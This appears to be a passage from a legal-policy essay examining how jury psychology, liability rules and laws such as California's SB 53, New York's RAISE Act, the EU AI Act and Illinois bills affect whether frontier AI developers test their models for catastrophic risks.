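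In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues tested 1,326 American adults. They wrote 30 stories in which a man called John causes harm, each in five versions that differed only in John's state of mind. In one story, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there although he is aware of a substantial risk that cyclists will hit them.

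In one experiment, 201 people read definitions based on the *Model Penal Code* and chose the level of fault that fitted each story. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with clearer definitions and 96 new people.

| John's state of mind | Correct answers, 2011 | Most common mistake, 2011 | Correct answers, 2014 |
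|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | Knowledge (14%) | 81% |
| Knowledge | 50% | Recklessness (30%) | 53% |
| Recklessness | 40% | Knowledge (42%) | 47% |
| Negligence | 48% | Recklessness (31%) | 63% |
| Blameless | 88% | Negligence (8%) | 78% |

In 2011, people who read about a reckless John were slightly more likely to say he acted knowingly than recklessly.

The wording of the stories caused some of this confusion. When John realized that harm was "very likely" and went ahead anyway, 42% of people correctly called him reckless. When he realized there was "some risk", 70% did. Across nine stories, changes like this raised the average from about 45% to 59%. The researchers had picked those nine partly because people found them easier, so 59% is probably an overestimate. If an executive writes that misuse is "very likely", jurors may therefore find that the executive knew people would be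 hurt, although the law requires practical certainty for that finding.

Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9. In the first 2014 experiment, they gave 5.7 for purpose, 4.9 for knowledge, 4.8 for recklessness, 3.4 for negligence and 1.4 when John was blameless. Clearer wording helped people tell knowledge from recklessness but did not lead them to punish the two differently. Ginther and colleagues conclude that people typically do not think John is more blameworthy for acting knowingly than for acting recklessly. Company B's executives would therefore gain little sympathy by pointing out that they were not certain anybody would be hurt.

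These experiments don't test how jurors decide whether a risk was justified, which may be the hardest question about releasing an AI model. John never has a good reason for taking the risk, and the researchers removed the word "unjustified" from the 2014 definitions because it would have been a distraction. In a trial over a useful model, the lawyers might argue mainly about whether its benefits justified the risk.

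### Convicting people who only suspected

John's state of mind in those stories concerned a result, such as an injury. A model's capability is a fact rather than a result, and *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) studied knowledge of facts. In one of its nine stories, John's uncle, who spends time with drug dealers, pays him $100 to take a duffel bag across the border and says with a wink that it contains coffee. Some participants also read that John realized the bag contained drugs, and others read that he thought there was a good chance it did.

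The researchers first described each crime without mentioning any mental state. Across the nine stories, 88% of people convicted John when he realized the truth and 82% when he only suspected it. Fewer than half convicted him when the possibility had not occurred to him. The researchers then told new participants that the crime required knowledge, defined the term, and printed "knowingly" in bold. Even so, 81% convicted John when he only suspected the truth.

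To find out why, the researchers asked another group for both a verdict and a judgment of John's state of mind. In the stories where he only suspected, 33% said he knew, compared with 18% of people who were not asked for a verdict. The researchers think people unconsciously adjust their view of what John knew to match their sense that he deserves punishment. This adjustment can explain only part of the result, because 33% is far below 81%. Many people apparently convicted John without believing he met the definition they had just read.

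The defense that Company A's managers only suspected the danger might therefore work better with a judge, who can dismiss a weak case or overturn a verdict, than with jurors. However, the experiment probably exaggerates the managers' risk of conviction, because the researchers did not tell participants to acquit John if they had a reasonable doubt, and nobody argued his side. In a real trial, the managers' lawyers could spend days arguing about the meaning of "knowingly".

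Company D might also struggle to convince jurors that nobody there had thought of biological weapons. The researchers designed some stories to show negligence, with mildly suspicious circumstances and no description of what John was thinking. Even so, 36% of people thought he was aware of the risk or knew the truth, and about two-thirds convicted him in a separate experiment. The conviction rate fell below half only when the researchers stated outright that he had not thought of the possibility, an assurance that real jurors never receive.

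People also tend to see foreseen harm as intentional. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about an executive who approved a profitable plan after learning that it would harm the environment, and 82% said he harmed it intentionally. When the plan would help the environment instead, fewer than one in four said he helped it intentionally. Mueller, Solan and Darley (2012), whose work Ginther and colleagues summarize, described an employer who sends a worker to do an emergency repair that electrocutes him. In the reckless version, 35% of readers said the employer acted intentionally, even when he thought the chance of injury was only 3%. Jurors might therefore find the intent needed for aiding and abetting more readily than the Supreme Court did in *Taamneh*, although a judge would give them a stricter definition of intent than the everyday one.

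Neither study involved another person who chose to cause the harm, as a poisoner who uses an AI model does. Awad and colleagues (2020) came closer by describing crashes in cars that a person and a computer drove together. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the computer less than the human driver. The human drivers were careless rather than malicious, so the study is only weak evidence of how jurors might divide the blame between Company B and a poisoner.

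### Blame for staying ignorant

*Why blame the ostrich?* (Kirfel and Hannikainen, 2023) reports two experiments based on the *Jewell* case. The courier in the experiments carries a suitcase that he deliberately avoids inspecting. According to a later review, *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025), participants thought a willfully ignorant person knew more about the crime than someone who suspected nothing. They blamed him more than the unsuspecting person but less than someone who knew the truth. They also expected that, if each had to divide money with somebody else, the unsuspecting person would share it equally and the willfully ignorant one would steal.

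These judgments give some support to scholars who think willful ignorance deserves punishment, but less than knowledge does. If a crime requires knowledge, however, jurors usually must either convict the defendant of it or acquit, and the 2018 experiments suggest that many would convict.

The review also describes an experiment about a chief executive who launches a harmful product without knowing of the harm. Participants thought he was more likely to have launched it even if he had known when he had chosen not to find out. When the researchers stated what he would have done with the information, his choice to stay ignorant had less effect on how much people blamed him. In another study, people blamed willfully ignorant characters less when the information was costly to obtain.

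Company A would do badly by both measures if its evaluation was easy to run and its managers were determined to release the model whatever the result. The company would do better if the evaluation would have taken a year. Jurors might also sympathize if the managers would have delayed the release after a bad result, although that is a weak excuse.

Participants in these studies knew for certain that the person had chosen ignorance. Jurors would have to work out from emails and schedules why Company A canceled its evaluation, and might accept an innocent explanation.

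### Punishing companies for weighing lives against costs

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. The judge later reduced the award to about $1.1 billion. The jury made the award partly because the company had compared the cost of burn injuries with the cost of changing its design. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) tested whether jurors punish companies for making this kind of comparison.

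Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about car accidents. In some versions, the manufacturer had analyzed the risk and decided that a safer design was not worth the cost. People were more likely to award punitive damages against a company that had done this analysis. Awards also rose when the company placed a higher value on its customers' lives, although a higher value should make a company more willing to pay for safety. The larger figure in the company's documents may have led people to think of larger awards.

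MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the main result unsurprising after the public anger over the Ford Pinto. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that Ford had prepared the calculation that drew this anger for a federal regulator, and that it concerned fires after rollovers in American cars generally. In the popular account, Ford had calculated that burn deaths from rear impacts in the Pinto would cost it less than an $11 part. A document can therefore anger people even if the company wrote it for a legitimate purpose.

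Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the analysis was presented. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* compared potential jurors with state judges, who made fewer errors. The jurors applied negligence rules especially badly when the chance of harm was low and the possible loss large, as it would be in a case about an AI-assisted attack. These articles are weak replications because they share an author, and the comparison with judges also used almost 500 potential jurors, who may have been the same people.

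Researchers have also found that people judge a company more harshly once they know an accident has happened. Reid Hastie and Viscusi asked some people to assess a railroad's risks in advance and others to decide, after an accident, whether it should pay punitive damages. They concluded that hindsight is likely to make juries set such damages poorly. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that the study does not justify changing the system. The two groups answered different questions, so hindsight may not explain the whole difference between them.

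Most of the experiments on levels of fault and on blame involved people deciding alone, but deliberation does not necessarily make jurors more moderate. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book by Viscusi and four colleagues that reports some twenty experiments. When mock jurors deliberated, their punitive awards became larger and less predictable. In 2008, however, the Supreme Court declined to rely on mock-jury research by some of Viscusi's co-authors because Exxon, the defendant, had partly funded it.

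Viscusi's results are a warning for the version of Company B that adds classifiers but decides that vetting users does not justify ten more weeks of delay. A memo comparing that delay with two expected deaths would help show a judge that the company weighed the risk sensibly, but it might anger a jury. The results are much weaker evidence that jurors punish safety testing in general, because Viscusi's companies had decided against a safety improvement. A developer that tests its model and then adds every recommended safeguard would look far better to jurors.

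### Avoiding free information

People have reasons besides fear of lawsuits to avoid a test. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) found that people avoid information even when nobody can sue them. In their experiment on "moral wiggle room", one player could either take $6 and leave an anonymous partner $1, or take $5 and leave the partner $5. When players could see all the amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

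In a second version, players saw only their own payments. There was an even chance that the partner's payments were swapped, so that taking $6 would also be better for the partner. Players could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% never did. When taking $6 would in fact leave the partner worse off, only 38% of players chose the equal split. Many people were apparently willing to be generous when they knew the facts, but preferred not to learn them.

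That last group had only 16 players, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Vu and colleagues (2023) combined the results of 22 papers with 6,531 participants. About 40% of people avoided the free information, and the chance to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop in the original experiment. People who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to choose generously than people who received the information automatically. These results suggest that ignorance changes how some people behave, and that people who care more about others are more likely to look.

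Kirfel and colleagues point out that ignorance can protect a person's self-image as well as his reputation. An executive might therefore avoid an alarming test result without thinking about a trial. Managers who want to think well of themselves may need stronger pressure to test than the economic model in the previous section predicts, because the model omits this motive.

It is hard to know how strong this motive is in a company. A player gave up one dollar by being generous, while a developer might lose many millions by delaying a release. The player also decided alone and in private, whereas a developer employs scientists who may insist on running the test and complain if managers refuse.

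Sharing a decision can also make people less careful. In another version of the 2007 experiment, two players chose together, and the partner lost money only if both chose selfishly. About 65% of players did so, compared with 26% of those who decided alone. Members of a committee approving a model's release might likewise each rely on someone else to object. Unlike the players, they can talk to one another, and their emails may later show who raised a concern and who dismissed it.

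## Laws that require testing or protect those who test

A statute that requires testing makes it harder for managers to avoid learning about a danger. Regulators can then check whether the company ran the test and published the result, which is usually easier to prove than what its executives believed. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed such laws for frontier developers, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Legislators can also make testing less risky for companies by restricting how opponents use the results.

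### California, New York and the European Union

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, check models against them, add safeguards and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card.

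SB 53 does not name any test that a developer must run. In effect, each company writes its own rules in a framework, and the state holds it to them. The penalty section mentions no mental state, so the attorney general need not show that anyone knew the company was breaking its framework. The law is more lenient about misleading statements on catastrophic risk, allowing those that were both reasonable and made in good faith. An honest but careless statement can therefore be a violation, which makes the standard close to negligence.

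New York's law is nearly the same as California's but takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also register with the state's financial regulator, which can add its own reporting requirements.

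The two states differ in when a developer must report a serious incident. California allows 15 days after the developer "discovers" it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the developer has 72 hours once it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. Neither reporting period starts if nobody reads the log that records a model's escape. If an engineer reads the log but fails to see what it means, the period has probably started in New York, but perhaps not in California.

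Only the European Union requires developers to test their models to an outside standard. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (RGPD, *Article 55*). They must also report serious incidents and reduce the risks they find. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes as under review. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

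*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently". Fault is still required, but negligence is enough. A company with worldwide turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million for one infringement. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses to let it examine a model.

| Law | What the developer must do | Fault required | Maximum penalty | Can victims sue under it? |
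|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarize risk assessments at release, report serious incidents within 15 days | None stated, but reasonable misstatements made in good faith are lawful | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
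| AI Act (European Union) | Evaluate models by state-of-the-art methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Intention or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Act gives them no claim for damages |

Victims can still sue under other laws. Both American statutes leave existing remedies in place, so an injured person could bring a negligence claim and cite the company's violation of its framework as evidence of carelessness. In the EU, new product liability rules apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The rules treat software as a product. Courts must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence or has broken mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.

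### How these laws would affect the four companies

Company B is the easiest case because it released the model without the stronger safeguards its framework called for. California's attorney general could seek a penalty without proving what the executives understood. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, far less than a developer might lose by delaying a release, so the law depends heavily on embarrassing developers and creating evidence for other lawsuits.

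Company B could also change its framework. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and the justification for it, so the executives could raise the threshold on the day of the release and justify it a month later. They would still have to summarize the alarming result immediately.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Breaches are easier to catch when commitments are precise, so the law gives developers a reason to write vague commitments.

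Whether Company A broke California's law depends on what it promised in its framework. If it promised a full evaluation before each release, canceling the evaluation was a violation whatever the managers' motive. If it promised only "appropriate testing", the short automated test might have been enough. European regulators would have a stronger case, because they could ask whether that test reflected the state of the art.

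SB 53 does little about Company C. Every frontier developer must publish a way for people to contact it, and Company C has done so, but the provision doesn't require anyone to read the messages. The company's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to serious incidents, so the attorney general could argue that leaving the inbox unread violates that part of the framework. However, SB 53 only counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident can cover the death of one person.

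The laws help most with Company D, where nobody thought of biological weapons. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with such weapons, and a company cannot write a framework about catastrophic risk without reading the definition. So a legislature can remove the excuse that nobody thought of a danger. But a developer that builds an equally capable model using fewer than 10^26 computing operations owes none of these duties in California or New York.

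### Federal preemption

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

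In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models.

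A federal law could also preempt tort claims, depending on its wording. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag, even though the federal statute preserved common-law liability, because a federal rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. If Congress let AI developers choose among several testing methods, a developer might argue that a jury could not call its choice careless.

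### Illinois SB 3444

A legislature can also reward testing by limiting the liability of companies that do it. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from a model's autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly", had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report summarizing its test results.

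OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reported that critics considered it unusually permissive. The day after Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). That act would instead have set out how people could sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

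SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. After several deadline extensions, it went back to the Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). That usually means a bill has stalled. On July 6, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the audits begin in 2028 and that the law contains no private right of action.

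The best argument for a shield like SB 3444 is that it rewards developers for testing and disclosure. A company might publish more if doing so didn't expose it to ruinous claims based on hindsight. But the bill would have removed liability for negligence once the harm was large enough. A developer that negligently enabled a poisoning could be liable if 99 people were seriously injured, but not if 100 were.

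The shield would also have given developers more reason to stay ignorant of dangers, because recklessness depends on what the company noticed. In the worked example about testing incentives, a developer that ran a $2 million test too weak to detect anything had a total expected cost of $12 million, because victims could still win half the time by proving negligence. With the shield, that cost would fall to $2 million, while testing properly and fixing the model would still cost $17 million.

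Company B would have lost the shield because it broke its own framework and a jury could readily find it reckless. Company A would have kept it only if its protocol did not promise the canceled evaluation and its managers were not reckless. Company C would probably have kept it despite leaving the reports unread after release. The protocol had to explain how the developer would monitor for critical harm, but the developer had to follow it only "prior to the release" of the model.

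Another provision would have treated a developer with a similar protocol as complying with the whole subsection if it accepted the EU's safety code or let a federal agency evaluate its models. The sponsors probably meant to excuse developers only from the publication duties, but because the subsection also requires them not to be reckless, a developer's lawyers could have argued that the provision protected even a reckless company.

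### Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, proposed nearly the opposite of SB 3444. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make a frontier developer pay for catastrophic harm from its model even if it had been careful, which removes the developer's main defense. The thresholds, including 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, are similar to those in SB 3444, which would instead give the developer special protection in such a disaster.

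The bill would let victims add up deaths from all of one developer's models over twelve months, so a hundred separate deaths caused by its chatbots could count as a catastrophe. The early victims would not know whether the total would reach 100. A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance, so a company without enough money to pay would still have too little reason to be careful.

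The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would apply to smaller harms as well. It would classify frontier models as products. To decide whether a model is defective, courts would consider whether the developer's tests were reasonable in scope, rigor and independence, and whether red teams had enough time and access to find foreseeable failures.

| Bill | Harm covered | When the developer is liable | How testing matters |
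|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, by certain means | If it was reckless or meant the harm, or if it loses the shield and the victim proves an ordinary claim | Publishing and following a testing protocol is a condition of protection |
| Catastrophic harm bill | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, $1 billion in damage, or major disruption of infrastructure | Whenever its model caused the harm | It makes no difference to liability |
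| Product liability bill | Any harm that state product liability law covers | If the model was defective and caused the harm | Poor testing is evidence of a defect |

The product liability bill most directly addresses companies that avoid creating evidence. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, a court could infer that the missing records would have hurt its case. Company A would gain little from canceling its evaluation, because the court could hold the absence of a result against it. Company C would have to explain why it had no record of investigating reports. Company B would have the records, but they would show that it released the model despite a known risk.

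The inference could be unfair to a company that lost files by accident or reasonably thought a test unnecessary. The bill reduces this risk by letting judges decide whether to draw the inference. Developers could still meet the requirement with many uninformative test results, so judges would have to examine what the tests could have found.

### Lawyers' privilege and a privilege for self-criticism

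Two protections in American law could help a developer keep candid test results secret, but neither fits ordinary safety testing well. One covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the other covers many documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. After the 2019 theft of data on about 100 million Capital One customers, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. A court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. A developer that evaluates every model before release would have even more trouble arguing that its lawyers needed the results.

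Trying to preserve privilege can damage safety work. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who respond to computer break-ins, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of written reports, or not to write reports, which made it harder for victims to learn from the attack. An AI developer that followed the same advice might run a good evaluation and then fail to tell its engineers what to fix.

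Some companies have asked courts for a separate privilege for self-critical analysis. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff reviewed a patient's death, reasoning that doctors would not criticize one another frankly if lawyers could read the minutes. Courts have rarely extended this protection to other industries. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews that a shipping company had conducted before an accident, reasoning that companies had many other reasons to conduct such reviews, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits.

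A legislature could create a stronger privilege for AI evaluations. If Company A's managers canceled their evaluation for fear of creating evidence, the privilege might have led them to let it go ahead, but it would not have helped if they were worried about the launch date. Company C would be largely unaffected because its reports came from outsiders. Company B would benefit most, since it could hide the result that showed what its executives knew. A sensible statute would withdraw the privilege from any company that failed to act promptly on what it found.

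### What happened with environmental audits

Environmental law has precedents for protecting companies that look for their own violations. In 1993, Oregon became the first state to create a privilege for companies that audit their own compliance. More than twenty other states later adopted a privilege, immunity from penalties for violations that companies disclosed, or both. The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed the privileges because they could hide evidence of pollution. Its 1995 policy instead reduced penalties for companies that found violations, reported them promptly and corrected them.

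The privileges alone do not seem to have achieved much. A 1998 survey of manufacturers by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no significant difference in auditing between states with audit laws and states without them. Immunity and inspections appear to matter more. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations to the EPA if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if state law gave them immunity for what they disclosed.

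In a later study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But the companies had chosen to report, so the more conscientious ones may have improved anyway. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that companies using the EPA's policy mostly disclosed minor violations, such as missing paperwork, while the agency's inspectors found more serious ones.

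These studies suggest that an AI law should be lenient toward developers that disclose and fix a danger, while giving regulators a real chance of finding it first. Under such a rule, Company A would have a reason to finish its evaluation, Company B would get a lower penalty only if it added the safeguards, and Company C would have to start reading its reports before it could disclose what they contain. Developers could abuse the rule by reporting many trivial faults to build a reputation for openness, so regulators would need to compare companies' disclosures with the results of independent tests.

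### Reporting duties for chemicals and cars

Since 1977, American chemical companies have had to tell the EPA immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 1991, the agency offered to limit penalties for companies that searched their files and handed over anything they should already have reported. More than 100 companies took part and submitted over 10,000 studies and reports. Despite the duty to report, companies had evidently left a great deal of information unreported until the agency offered leniency and set a deadline.

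That duty also applies only to information a company already has, so a manufacturer that runs no tests has nothing to report. The European Union therefore requires companies to supply basic safety data before they can sell most chemicals in significant quantities. But a German government review in 2018 found that about a third of the registrations it checked for the highest-volume chemicals lacked required data, so someone also needs to check that companies have done the required testing.

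Since the early 2000s, carmakers in the United States have had to send regulators regular data on deaths, injuries and complaints, under a law Congress passed after deadly failures of Firestone tires on Ford vehicles. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over eleven years and agreed in 2015 to pay $70 million. The regulator was also at fault in some cases. It had the Wisconsin trooper's report that connected General Motors' ignition switch to airbag failure, but its staff overlooked the connection. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the agency for poor data and weak analysis. An AI regulator that collects hundreds of incident reports without enough experts to read them would resemble Company C.

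### Fixing a danger after an accident

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 keeps plaintiffs from using later safety improvements as proof of fault or of a product defect. If Company B added classifiers the week after the poisoning, the victims generally could not use that to prove it should have added them earlier. Company C could likewise assign someone to read its inbox without weakening its position in court. The rule has exceptions. For example, if Company B's executives testified that classifiers were impossible to build, the victims could show that the company had already built them.

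The rule protects repairs better than it protects investigations, because most federal courts treat a report on what went wrong as separate from the improvement that follows it. If Company A finally ran its canceled evaluation after the poisoning, the victims could probably use the result as evidence, but not the safeguards the company then added. Legislators could extend the rule to tests a company runs after an accident, but a company might then delay testing until someone was hurt. The California Supreme Court held in 1974 that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products.

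### Employees, outside researchers and auditors

SB 53's whistleblower provisions bar a developer from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

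If Company A's scientists used the channel to complain about the canceled evaluation, those quarterly reports would make it hard for the directors to claim that nobody told them. A safety engineer at Company B could take the alarming result to the attorney general. At Company C, an employee who noticed the unread messages might qualify for protection, but only if her job involved managing the risk of serious incidents. California's new protections cover only such employees, so a company with no safety staff may have nobody who qualifies, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

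SB 53 offers no reward for reporting. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) that employees exposed 41% of the frauds they studied in health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Rewards could also attract exaggerated claims or encourage employees to let a problem grow before reporting it.

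Companies' terms of service often forbid outside researchers from doing the kind of probing that reveals a model's dangers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from closing an account, and it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives advice on pathogens.

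With such protection, researchers might discover after release what Company A's managers chose not to learn before it, or publicly confirm the result that Company B ignored. Company C would receive more reports, but they would help only if it read them. Someone planning a poisoning might also pose as a researcher. Developers could require people to register before testing weapons capabilities, but they should not be allowed to stop registered researchers from publishing general findings, because they could then make silence a condition of the safe harbor.

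Independent auditors can insist on seeing things that employees and researchers may never have access to, but companies that choose and pay their own auditors tend to get favorable reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

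Obernolte's federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes some of these protections. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer would still choose the auditor. For the very largest developers, federally licensed organizations would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An organization could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

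That last rule gives the organizations a strong reason to look for problems, though some might protect themselves by recommending every safeguard they could think of. Company B would then have received its warning from someone it could not quietly overrule, and Company A could not have avoided scrutiny just by canceling its own test. The outcome for Company C would depend on whether the auditor only confirmed that the reporting address existed or checked who had answered the messages.
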